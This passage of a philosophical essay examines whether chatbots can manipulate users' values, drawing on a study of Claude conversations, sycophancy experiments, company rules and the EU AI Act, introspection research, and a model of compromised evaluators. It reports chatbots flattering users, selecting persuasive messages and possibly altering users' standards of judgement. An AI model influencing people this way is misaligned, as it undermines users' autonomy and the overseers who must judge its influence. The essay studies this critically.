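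Because values rarely show up in a transcript, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. For value judgements, the rating depends on who does the judging. A conversation gets the lowest rating if the chatbot asks what matters to the user and she works out her own position. It gets the highest if she leaves her moral judgements entirely to the chatbot, for instance by saying that she trusts its ethics more than her own. A single confident verdict can get a middle rating when the stakes are high, as when the chatbot tells a student torn between art and engineering that his parents are right and art leads to unemployment.

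Severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would see about 76,000 such cases daily. The rates of severe potential for value judgements and for actions were lower but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of at least one of these kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

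These instructions might well lead a rater to judge Mara's chatbot too favorably. She argued with it, and pushing back counts under them as a sign that a user is forming her own view. If the chatbot confined itself to true statements about farming and left the conclusion to her, a rater would find little to object to. It was suspect because of the rule that selected its messages, which a transcript doesn't show. The instructions also exempt a chatbot that agrees with values the user already holds, so an assistant that kept an earlier Mara comfortable with eating steak would pass too.

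A separate set of instructions covers distortion that has already happened and distinguishes it from "genuine moral learning", in which the user reflects on what the chatbot said, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her values. "I've decided" counts as a sign of healthy development, while "you convinced me" is more suspicious. That seems unfair to a user who was persuaded by a good argument and says so. The phrase alone doesn't establish distortion, though, because the raters also look for signs of regret, which a contented Mara would never show.

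The researchers found no cases of actual value distortion in the main sample. They did find distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretted actions in 0.018%, including sending romantic messages that Claude had drafted. As the researchers acknowledge, people may take months to regret a value, and few would return to the same conversation to complain. They would expect to find almost no cases even if value distortion were common, so finding none is almost no evidence that it is rare.

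The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower where the transcript showed distorted values or actions, but the researchers identified those cases partly by users' regret, so we can learn little from the lower ratings.

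The ratings suggest that Bob's problem could arise in practice. A developer who trained a chatbot to earn more thumbs up could end up with more of what the instructions flag, without intending to. Developers usually train a *preference model* on human choices and use it to score a chatbot's answers, and the researchers tested one built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When it picked the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to draw out problematic replies, the share of disempowering answers neither rose nor fell substantially, so it favoured them less than the users did but didn't select against them.

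### What companies and the law forbid

Rules for deployed systems mostly name kinds of influence in ordinary language and leave someone to judge how they apply. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, lists being non-manipulative as part of honesty (thezvi reproduces and discusses the list in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). Under the constitution, Claude should not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. This is close to Mele's idea of bypassing, but adds a standard for emotional appeals.

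*Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) plays a similar role for OpenAI's models. One passage, reposted on the developer site CSDN, commits the company not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Elsewhere, the document instructs the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, with examples including psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. Including selective emphasis matters because it covers a chatbot that says only true things, like the person who reported ten heads out of a thousand tosses. OpenAI has since revised the document.

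Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

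| Rule | Causes it names | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Exploiting psychological weaknesses, bypassing rational agency, inaccurate or irrelevant appeals to emotion | Nothing about the result |
| OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec | Psychological manipulation, concealment, selective emphasis | That the assistant is steering for an agenda of its own |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, exploiting certain vulnerabilities | Distorted behaviour and significant harm, actual or likely |

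Of the three, the European rule would be the hardest to apply to Mara. She did change what she eats, and perhaps the chatbot impaired her ability to decide. But a court would also have to find significant harm, and whether giving up meat harmed her depends partly on whether her new view is right. The law is therefore partly a test of content as well as process. That may be sensible for a law that carries heavy fines, but a system could change many people's values by dubious means and stay legal as long as nobody could show that it harmed them.

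OpenAI's wording depends on whose agenda it was. Mara's chatbot may have had none, and merely kept the habits that training had rewarded.

Anthropic's constitution also offers the rule of thumb that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Few chatbots could comfortably tell Mara, "I chose that fact because it works on people like you." But a chatbot can disclose only what it can report about itself. If training selected its habits by their effect on people, it might sincerely tell her that it mentioned the battery hens because they were relevant.

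## How well can people tell what changed their values?

People can also be sincere and wrong about why they did something. Suppose Mara's year was messier than any of the five versions. She read some of the books, took the job and talked to the chatbot in the evenings. When a friend asks what changed her mind, she says it was the books. Anyone applying a process test to her also needs to know what changed her mind, and her answer is usually the only one available.

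### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence that people's accounts of what influenced them are unreliable comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

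In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". This raised the chance that they would later give a related answer, such as Tide when asked to name a detergent, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all could remember the pairs, but hardly any mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

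Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked what caused their behaviour, they apply a theory about what usually causes that sort of behaviour rather than looking inward. For example, they would attribute a preference for some stockings to quality rather than position on a table, because only quality seems a plausible reason. On this account, people will be right whenever the real cause is also the plausible one, but a stranger applying the same theory would be right just as often.

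Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested that prediction. They had women read a job application from a would-be counsellor, varying five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then estimated how much each detail had affected their opinions of her. For her intelligence, their estimates correlated 0.94 with the real effects. But people who had seen only a summary of the details, and guessed, did equally well, at 0.98. For how much they liked her, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the guessers were again about as accurate. (Critics later reanalysed the data and found evidence that the readers did have some insight.)

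If Mara works like these readers, her answer tells her friend very little, because books are a respectable explanation for a moral conviction. Suppose she would credit the books 95% of the time if they had changed her mind, and 80% of the time if the job had. A friend who had thought the two equally likely should now be

$$\frac{95}{95+80} \approx 54\%$$

confident that it was the books. The figures are invented, but her sincerity makes no difference to them.

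### Were the experiments fair?

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, think the stocking experiment proves much less than it seems to. Shoppers tend to look from left to right, and may prefer each new pair so long as it seems no worse than the one before. That rule favours the last pair, and a shopper who follows it is right to say she was judging quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, since nobody would say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

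A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article adds that the stockings were identical, so people had no real reason for their choice that they could have found by looking inward. It compares the study to testing colour vision in dim light. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that the article understates the evidence for unconscious influence.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection in a different way. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection is supposed to reveal only the process. This defence may well succeed, but it doesn't help Mara's friend, who wants to know the causes.

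*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people know what drives their choices. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features. The researchers estimated from these choices how much weight each person gave to each feature, then compared those weights with the ones the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. The researchers also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy, but the people who had made the choices still described them better.

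So people can know a good deal about what they weigh without knowing how those things came to matter to them. Someone could report correctly that the size of a home mattered most to her and have no idea why it did. Mara could likewise be right that suffering now matters more to her than taste, but wrong about what made it matter. The participants also had advantages that she lacked, since they saw the features in a table and were told at the start to notice how they were choosing.

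### Forgetting that anything changed

One experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe is closer to Mara's case because it changed opinions instead of choices. In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman surveyed high-school students about 30 social issues, including busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth student, who persistently argued for the other side. The fourth student was secretly working for the researchers. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it, and those who had opposed it did so much less strongly.

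The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and reminded them that the questionnaires were on file. On average, the former supporters remembered opposing busing. No student said the discussion had changed their position, and most said it had broadened their awareness or supported what they already thought. Students in a control group recalled their old opinions accurately, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result.

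A person who believes she has always held a value has no reason to ask what changed it, which is a worse problem for a process test than naming the wrong cause. Mara is partly protected from this mistake because she remembers eating lamb. Someone whose chatbot had gradually made her more lenient about nepotism might have no comparable memory from which to tell that her view had changed.

### Arguing for an answer you never gave

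Researchers at Lund University used a conjuring trick to study how people explain opinions they don't hold. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a concealed slip of paper had come away, reversing the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor everybody's email now seemed to have agreed that they should be allowed to do it.

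Only 31% of the participants caught both reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when people had chosen the most extreme rating on the scale, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Hall and colleagues argue that the survey answers reflected real values, because the reversals people missed had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on a nine-point scale and the issues were prominent in Swedish public debate. But some of the answers, which people circled on a form in a park, may not have reflected strongly held values. Politically active participants caught more of the reversals about current issues than about abstract principles, so involvement in a particular question may offer some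 protection against missing a reversal.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, gave 140 people a survey about Swedish politics on a tablet that secretly moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read the altered answers aloud and confirm them, and the other half also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. A few minutes later, and again after about a week, attitudes in both groups had shifted towards the false answers, but considerably more among people who had explained them. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but people who were more politically involved did not.

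This is a problem for process tests, because under most of them giving reasons counts in a change's favor. The participants who explained their answers thought about a political question, found arguments and ended up with a view those arguments supported. A later interviewer might have taken this for reasoned reflection. But the tablet had determined which conclusion they argued for, and they would presumably have found equally good arguments for the opposite one if their first answers had been different. Even a perfectly accurate report of their reasoning could have left out the tablet's influence.

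The effect has limits. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), Swedish voters detected no more than 22% of altered answers on issues that divided the left from the right, and some changed their voting intentions. An Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. Its participants were also less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, which suggests that some trace of the original opinion survived. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, but doesn't claim that this lasted. The longest any of these effects is known to have lasted is a week, which is too short to establish a change of values.

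### Biased assistants and flattering chatbots

An AI writing assistant can do something similar without a trick. It suggests the next few words, and the writer accepts some of them and ends up with an essay in her own name containing arguments she might not have chosen. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people's opinions shifted after they wrote about social media with an assistant that favoured one side. The researchers thought the shift was probably temporary and no greater than the shifts advertising ordinarily causes.

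The researchers later gave 1,469 of the participants an explanation of the experiment, and they spent a median of 109 seconds on it. The explanation was a courtesy and an invitation to comment, so we can't tell from it whether learning about the bias reversed its effect. We have little reason to think a warning beforehand would do much better, since a warning about the AI's purpose made no detectable difference in the conspiracy experiment described earlier.

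A chatbot can also strengthen a view that the user brought to the conversation. Researchers call a chatbot *sycophantic* if it agrees with users whether or not they are right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tests this with a game in which people tried to discover a hidden rule, which was that the numbers had to be even. Among people who saw random examples that obeyed the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the rate among people who worked with GPT in its default form. The chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted what the person had already guessed.

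Suppose somebody guesses that the rule is "multiples of four". If the examples were random even numbers, only about half would be multiples of four, so five in a row would favour her guess over "even numbers" by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1/2}\right)^5 = 32.$$

But a chatbot that picks examples to match her guess would have shown her five multiples of four under either rule, so the real ratio is 1. This is the problem of the ten heads, except that her own guess determined which examples she saw. If someone asked why she was so sure, she would mention the examples, and each of them would be genuine.

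People can often tell that a chatbot is agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) relied partly on participants' impressions to confirm that its agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots behaved as intended. But people can notice the agreement without noticing its effects, just as the students who remembered "ocean" and "moon" didn't connect them with Tide. Noticing it doesn't put people off either. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic model with similar questions. Claude's users likewise gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement.

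Some people eventually work out what influenced them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who realised that their confidence rested on flattery, then lost motivation and began to doubt their work. Others welcomed the validation and said it had helped them. We can't tell from such comments how many users miss the flattery, because people who never noticed it had no reason to complain about it. The experiments with elite debaters suggest that false claims are hard to spot too.

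### Long histories and people with records

None of these experiments followed a deeply held value over several years. To show that somebody is wrong about a cause, researchers need to know the real one, and they usually know it because they arranged it themselves. They didn't arrange Mara's year, and they can't randomly assign religious conversions. How often people misjudge the history of their deepest values is therefore unknown. It could be less often than in the laboratory, because six months with goats is harder to overlook than an item's position on a table, and Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be accurate when a cause is both conspicuous and plausible.

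They also expect explanations to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget the real influences and fill the gaps with likely ones. This would make Mara's account of last January less reliable than a shopper's account of the past minute. But people can still recognize something of how they made decisions months earlier. In a study described by Newell and Shanks, doctors made prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, they looked at 12 charts, each showing how one doctor had weighed the patients' symptoms and history, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own approach. Their picks included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This study too tested whether people knew how they decided, not whether they knew how they had come to decide that way.

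Outsiders have no general advantage either. Observers did only as well as the women who read the job application, and worse than the people choosing homes. Goethals and Reckman could see changes in their students' views that the students couldn't, because they had the old questionnaires and a control group. A friend who had kept Mara's emails could check whether she turned against meat before or after she started the job. If she had already made up her mind by her first day, the job can't have changed it, even if she now remembers otherwise.

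### Seeing the true self in values we share

Someone with perfect records of how a person's values changed would still have to decide whether the change was authentic, and people's own values influence that decision. For example, a neglectful father who becomes devoted seems more true to himself than a devoted father who becomes neglectful. In 2014, the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that a change reflects someone's "true self" if they consider it morally good.

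In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the studies and confirmed the main finding, but with a smaller effect. When participants had to choose between answers, the moral direction of the change accounted for about 39% of the relevant variation in the original study and 20% in the replication, according to FORRT's catalogue entry *Value Judgments and the True Self*.

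Factors other than approval also influence these judgments. In their *Reply to decision letter #372*, written for the replication's reviewers, Lee and Feldman report that morally neutral changes scored lower on the true-self measure than either good or bad ones. People may therefore think that any morally important change reveals more about someone than a trivial one does. Lee and Feldman also found that changes in line with perceived social norms seemed somewhat truer to the self, but most of these correlations were weak, between 0.07 and 0.30. In *'True self' Journal Club*, Nina Strohminger, who has written about the true self with Newman and Knobe, concedes that it is less certain whether the pattern holds in every culture.

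This makes it less likely that the butcher and the vegan could share a process test. The vegan may look at Mara's mixed year and see her compassion finally coming out, while the butcher sees the effects of a salary and a chatbot. Both would think they were judging the causes. The language model that rated real conversations with Claude had to classify whether new views authentically represented users' values, and a human rater given the same task might find more authenticity in the views she agreed with.

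The experiments don't fully support this, because they asked about the true self rather than causes, and their participants judged brief descriptions of other people. The butcher and the vegan might still agree that a drug is a bad way to acquire a value. They are more likely to disagree about the job or the animals, where the history is more open to interpretation. Mara may have the same bias about herself. She approves of her new view, so she may easily conclude that she believed it deep down all along, much as Goethals and Reckman's students did about busing.

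## Does the test still work when the evaluators were changed by the same causes?

The butcher and the vegan disagree about Mara, but at least neither of them has talked to the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot becomes popular, and a few years later most people in her town think that eating animals is wrong. The council asks ten residents to find out whether the chatbot manipulated everybody. All ten have talked to it for years and changed their minds about meat in that time.

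These ten may be *compromised evaluators*, meaning the causes they are judging have distorted their understanding of those causes or their standards for judging them. An AI system that learned from the chatbot's conversations and then reviewed them could be in the same position.

### Four ways the panel can go wrong

Perhaps the company deletes conversations after a month, so nobody can look up what the chatbot told people. *Missing records* are a fairly mild problem if the panel knows about the gap. Its members can still ask the right question, say they don't know the answer, and leave the odds unchanged. A gap that nobody notices is more dangerous, like the one in the memories of Goethals and Reckman's students. A process test still works when records are missing, but it settles fewer cases.

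Suppose the records exist, but each member credits whichever cause she finds most respectable. This is *biased attribution*, and experiments on introspection suggest that people are prone to it even when nobody is manipulating them. In *Formulating Independence* (2019), Christensen describes Isaac, who loathes his country's president and is sure the man is a habitual liar. Isaac knows that loathing can distort his judgement, but it may also distort his estimate of how far it has done so, and his opinion of people who disagree with him. He is tempted to dismiss them as racists or dupes. If he does, their disagreement will put less pressure on his confidence, as Ballantyne observes of disagreement in general in *Debunking Biased Thinkers* (2015). Christensen thinks Isaac should be less confident than someone who felt calm about the president, but Christensen can't say by how much.

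A process test can still work despite biased attribution if the judges are biased in different directions. A panel that included both the butcher and the vegan would at least argue about the salary and the goats. The test does much worse if the chatbot has told everyone the same flattering story, such as that they think for themselves.

*Altered standards* are worse. Suppose the chatbot has taught people that a moral view is well founded if it feels compassionate, and that asking for the other side's case is coldhearted. The panel reads every transcript, finds a great deal of compassion and hardly any counterarguments, and approves the change. Its members have the facts right and have applied their test carefully. More care wouldn't help, because they would still be checking for the wrong thing. A process test fails in this case unless some judge still holds the old standards.

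The last fault is *control of the evidence*. If the company chooses which conversations the panel reads, the panel has the problem of the ten heads, though it is now investigating the persuasion rather than undergoing it. Judges with sound standards can allow for this if they know who chose the sample, because they can give it little weight and treat the other conversations as missing evidence. If they don't know, they will approve the change for reasons that look excellent. Williams's critical theory principle doesn't solve the problem, because the panel would have to rely on the company's own files to find out what the company's power had produced.

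### What ten approvals are worth

A small model shows how much a shared fault matters. Suppose the panel starts by assuming a 50% chance that the chatbot manipulated the town. Unaffected judges flag a manipulated change 80% of the time, and affected judges 10% of the time. Every judge wrongly flags a legitimate change 10% of the time. If the chatbot manipulated the town, there is a 20% chance that it affected all the judges, and otherwise it affected none.

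One judge could pass a manipulated change because she is unaffected but misses it, or because she is affected. The chance that she passes it is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.34.$$

She would pass a legitimate change 90% of the time. Since the odds were even to begin with, her approval leaves the chance of manipulation at

$$\frac{0.34}{0.34 + 0.9} \approx 27\%.$$

Now suppose all ten judges approve, and that their mistakes are independent apart from the shared fault. The chance of ten approvals is

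$$\text{manipulated: } 0.8 \times 0.2^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.0697, \qquad \text{legitimate: } 0.9^{10} \approx 0.3487,$$

so the chance of manipulation is now

$$\frac{0.0697}{0.0697 + 0.3487} \approx 17\%.$$

Adding more judges would not lower this figure any further. Ten unaffected judges would almost never all miss the manipulation, so if it happened, the judges must be affected. But affected judges looking at a manipulated change vote exactly as sound judges would vote on a legitimate one, with a 90% chance of approval each. The votes can't separate those two situations, however many there are, and the chance of manipulation never falls below

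$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 1} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

The same calculation gives very different results if the chatbot affects each judge separately, with a 20% chance for each, or if we somehow know that it affected none of them:

| Judges, all approving | Fault shared by all or none | Fault separate for each judge | No judge affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 18% |
| 2 | 19% | 12% | 5% |
| 3 | 17% | 5% | 1% |
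| 10 | 17% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Two judges who had certainly never met the chatbot would therefore be worth more than a thousand who might share its influence.

The panel's objections keep much more of their value as evidence than its approval does. With only one judge, a flag raises the chance of manipulation from 50% to 87%. If five out of ten judges flag the change, the chance is about 94%, since so many flags would be very unusual for a legitimate change or an affected panel. But one flag and nine approvals leave the chance at 17%, because even sound judges sometimes raise false alarms.

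All of these numbers are invented, and the 20% matters most. If manipulation had a 50% chance of affecting every judge, the panel's approval could never reduce the probability of manipulation below 33%. With a 90% chance, the limit would be 47%, and approval would provide almost no evidence. A more skilful manipulator would presumably affect more of the judges, so the panel's approval would be least informative about the most serious manipulation.

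### Would the other tests do any better?

Suppose the council asks the same ten residents to apply a content test instead, comparing the town's new values with what they think is right. They now hold those values, so they would approve whether or not the values were correct. Ten meat-eaters from the next town would disapprove either way. Each verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives the council no evidence about whether the values are correct.

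An endorsement test given after the change also fails, as it did for Mara's drug. Changing the evaluators' values is enough to spoil both tests, even if their standards of reasoning are left intact.

An influence that changes someone's values spoils a process test only if it also changes their standards for how values should be acquired. A chatbot could convert Mara to vegetarianism without changing her opinion that bribes and drugs are bad ways of acquiring convictions, and she could then use that opinion to judge what the chatbot did. The process test keeps this advantage only while the influence stays narrow. A chatbot that keeps whatever messages work might end up encouraging people to distrust counterarguments, because that makes them easier to persuade. It would then be changing their standards too, though nobody planned it.

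People could protect the other tests by writing their answers down in advance, since a drug can't alter a letter that Mara posted last year. A letter that lists approved values will resist corruption, but it will also rule out every good change the list didn't anticipate. A more flexible letter might say that she accepts whatever good arguments lead her to believe. That letter needs a process test, because someone has to decide whether the chatbot's arguments were good, and by then that evaluator may be compromised.

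### Setting the suspect reasoning aside

A panel member who suspects that the chatbot has damaged part of her thinking could try to judge the matter without relying on that part. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a principle of this kind, which he calls *Independence*. When you disagree with someone, you should assess how far to trust their opinion without relying on the reasoning that led to yours. His example is two friends with equally good records who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. The one who got $43 can't reason that since the answer is $43, her friend must have made a mistake. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, holds that you should give the conclusions of someone you consider your equal the same weight as your own.

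Christensen's later paper applies the idea to a drugged reasoner. Alicia works out a logic puzzle about birthdays and is 99% confident of her answer. She then learns that somebody had slipped her a drug that leaves people feeling clear-headed but makes 30% of their confident answers to such puzzles wrong. Christensen thinks she should now be about 70% confident, even if her logic was flawless. She reaches that figure by treating herself as an instrument with a known error rate and asking how often someone in her condition would be right.

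The panel can do the same. A member makes the mistake Alicia avoided if she reasons that eating animals is wrong, that the chatbot helped her see this, and that it must therefore be a good influence. She should instead ask how often people who had spent years with this chatbot would approve of its influence if it had manipulated them. The model above expresses this question in numbers.

Evidence that someone's reasoning is damaged can give that person a reason to doubt their conclusions without giving one to people who can check the reasoning themselves. Christensen imagines himself in a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra. If he might have taken the active pill, he should doubt his own answer to an algebra problem, but a bystander who can work through the problem has no reason to care what he took. Similarly, someone who has never used the chatbot can weigh Mara's arguments about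 meat without first discounting them for what it may have done to her mind.

### How much is left?

Setting suspect reasoning aside works well for a restaurant bill, because you have so much else to check your answer against. But a good manipulator might affect nearly everything a person would use to check herself. Christensen describes a man in an aluminium-foil hat who raises the same problem. The man announces that most people are deluded, and says Elvis appeared in his waffle and told him that only people with foil hats can think straight. He disputes practically every belief you might use to show that he is unreliable. If you set all those beliefs aside, you seem to have no grounds for preferring your opinion to his.

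Christensen's answer depends on what we do when we have little independent reason left to judge by. We could require people to revise their views unless they have independent reason to think themselves *more* reliable than the person who disagrees. That leads to scepticism, because nobody has such a reason against an opponent who disputes everything. Christensen prefers to require revision only as far as people have independent reason to think the other person *equally* reliable. Under this rule, we can safely ignore the man in the hat.

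It also gives a graded answer to an example of Elga's. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about a network of related moral, religious and factual questions. Elga suggests that if Ann sets that network aside, there may be no fact about how reliable she considers Beth. Christensen thinks Ann usually still has some basis for judging Beth's reliability, such as her belief that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments. But the more they disagree about, the smaller that basis is, and the less reason Ann has to change her mind.

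Christensen's rule lets sensible people dismiss critics in foil hats, but it would let a cult member dismiss her family just as easily. If the chatbot had changed only Mara's view of meat, she would still share most of her outlook with her old friends, so she would have good reason to listen when they said she had changed. If it had changed nearly everything she believed, she would have little independent reason to think them reliable, and so little reason to listen. Under the rule, then, thorough manipulation protects a person from criticism more than slight manipulation does. Direct evidence, such as a leaked memo about how the chatbot picked its messages, would still count against her view.

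One of Christensen's models shows the source of the problem. In it, 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate, and the other 1% come from a bad publisher and are 1% accurate. Your almanac and a stranger's disagree about 17 facts in a row, so one of them is almost certainly from the bad publisher. You can keep trusting yours only if you were already especially sure it came from a good publisher. Otherwise, the bad almanac is as likely to be yours as the stranger's. Mara would feel especially sure of her almanac whichever one she had, and her years with the chatbot are a reason not to rely on that feeling.

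The hardest case is Hui, who volunteers to test a drug that damages both ordinary logic and the ability to correct for the effects of drugs. Once she has taken it, her first impressions would often be wrong, but distrusting them because of the drug would rely on an ability the drug has damaged. Christensen admits that he has no clear idea what she ought to believe, and he doubts that a correct version of Independence must supply an answer. Vavova's reply to the global debunker also applies here, since a person who has set everything aside has nothing left to find a mistake with. A panel with altered standards is in Hui's position, except that Hui knows she took the drug and the panel may not know its standards were altered.

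### Trusting oneself anyway

Foley argues in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* that nobody can show that their own faculties are reliable without begging the question. Descartes tried to by arguing that God exists and would not let us be deceived about what we find impossible to doubt, but he had to rely on his own mind to follow the proof. Modern philosophers have tried to rule out massive error by arguing from the nature of truth or belief, and Foley thinks these attempts fail for the same reason. Some circularity is therefore unavoidable for everyone, including people who have never been manipulated.

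Foley says that rational people's opinions and methods can withstand their own "most severe critical scrutiny" (quoted in First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws*). He accepts that a brain in a vat, whose experiences all come from a computer, could meet this standard while being wrong about nearly everything. The panel could too, so although being rational in Foley's sense is an achievement, it is little evidence of whether the chatbot manipulated the town.

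Self-trust does answer the bad argument that the residents should give up their new values because they can't prove they weren't manipulated. Nobody could prove that. Christensen likewise suggests that people have some default entitlement to trust their own thinking when they have no evidence about its reliability. But that entitlement gives way when they have evidence that their thinking may be unreliable, such as several years of conversation with a machine that selects for persuasiveness.

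Foley also argues that a sceptic can reason against reason without contradicting herself. She can assume for the sake of argument that our faculties are reliable, apply them rigorously, and see whether she finds evidence that they are unreliable. The panel could use the same method. Someone whom the chatbot has taught to distrust counterarguments may still care about consistency, and so might notice that she would never have accepted such a rule from a meat company. Compromised evaluators can therefore discover that they are compromised, as long as the influence has left some of their standards intact and they have access to the relevant facts.

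They can also consult their own past opinions. Foley argues that if we reasonably trust our present opinions, we have grounds for some trust in other people's opinions and in our own past ones. So a resident who trusts her present judgment needs a reason to dismiss entirely the judgment she had during the thirty years she ate lamb.

### Justified without being able to tell

Foley and Christensen both offer advice for use from the inside. Srinivasan thinks that what matters may lie where reflection can't reach. Srinivasan, in *Radical Externalism* (2020), argues against *internalism*, the view that whether a belief is justified depends only on what the believer can find by introspection. *Externalists* deny this. For them, justification can depend on whether the belief has a reliable connection to the truth, even if the believer can't tell. She supports externalism with three cases:

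- **Nour**, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at a friend's house and comes away certain that the friend's father is racist. She can't point to anything he did. He is in fact racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle differences in how he treated her.
- **Charles**, who comes from a working-class family, encounters snobbery at his Oxford college. The Warden, who has a similar background and whom Charles has good reason to trust, tells him that he is being oversensitive. Charles goes on believing what he believed, and he is right.
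- **Radha** lives in rural India, and her husband beats her. Everyone she knows says that such beatings are the wife's fault. She has thought about it thoroughly and concluded that she deserves them.

Srinivasan judges that Nour and Charles are justified and Radha is not. Radha isn't to blame for her belief, and she has done as well as anyone could in her place. But the ideology around her has shaped the testimony she hears, the shame she feels and the way she reflects on both. It has altered her standards and controlled her evidence, and she would pass an endorsement test. If the panel in Mara's town reflects sincerely for a month and approves, all ten members may be in Radha's position, and the one resident who can't shake off a bad feeling about the chatbot may be in Nour's.

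Radha can't apply the advice to believe only what a reliable process supports, because she thinks she already does. If Charles followed Independence, he would have to take the Warden's verdict on his sensitivity seriously and lose some confidence in a correct belief. Telling people that their judgement is compromised can be a way of manipulating them, and the better they are at self-criticism, the better this works. Neither the panel, which needs to doubt itself, nor Charles, who doesn't, can tell by introspection which position they are in.

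Srinivasan accepts that externalism gives little guidance of this sort, but she doesn't think a theory has to. Aristotle asked what makes a good citizen, and Marx asked what was wrong with a whole society, without telling each person what to do next. She also mentions a compromise in which people would use an internalist concept of justification to manage their own beliefs and an externalist one to assess other people's. Pettigrew (2021), in *Radical epistemology, structural explanations, and epistemic weaponry*, recommends keeping several concepts of justification and argues that we need the internalist one to build defences against what he calls epistemic weapons, such as gaslighting. Johnson King (2022), in *Radical internalism*, agrees with Srinivasan that ideology distorts people's evidence and thinking but denies that this favours externalism.

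The verdicts are open to dispute. Internalists have long relied on the example of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who believes, for no reason he can detect, that the president is in New York. Most philosophers call his belief unjustified, and Srinivasan says that either both he and Nour are justified or neither is. A blog post, *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, argues that people often pick up on cues they can't describe, so Nour has no strong reason to distrust her hunch, whereas knowing a president's whereabouts by clairvoyance would be bizarre. If that is right, Nour's case doesn't show that a belief's justification can be wholly inaccessible to reflection.

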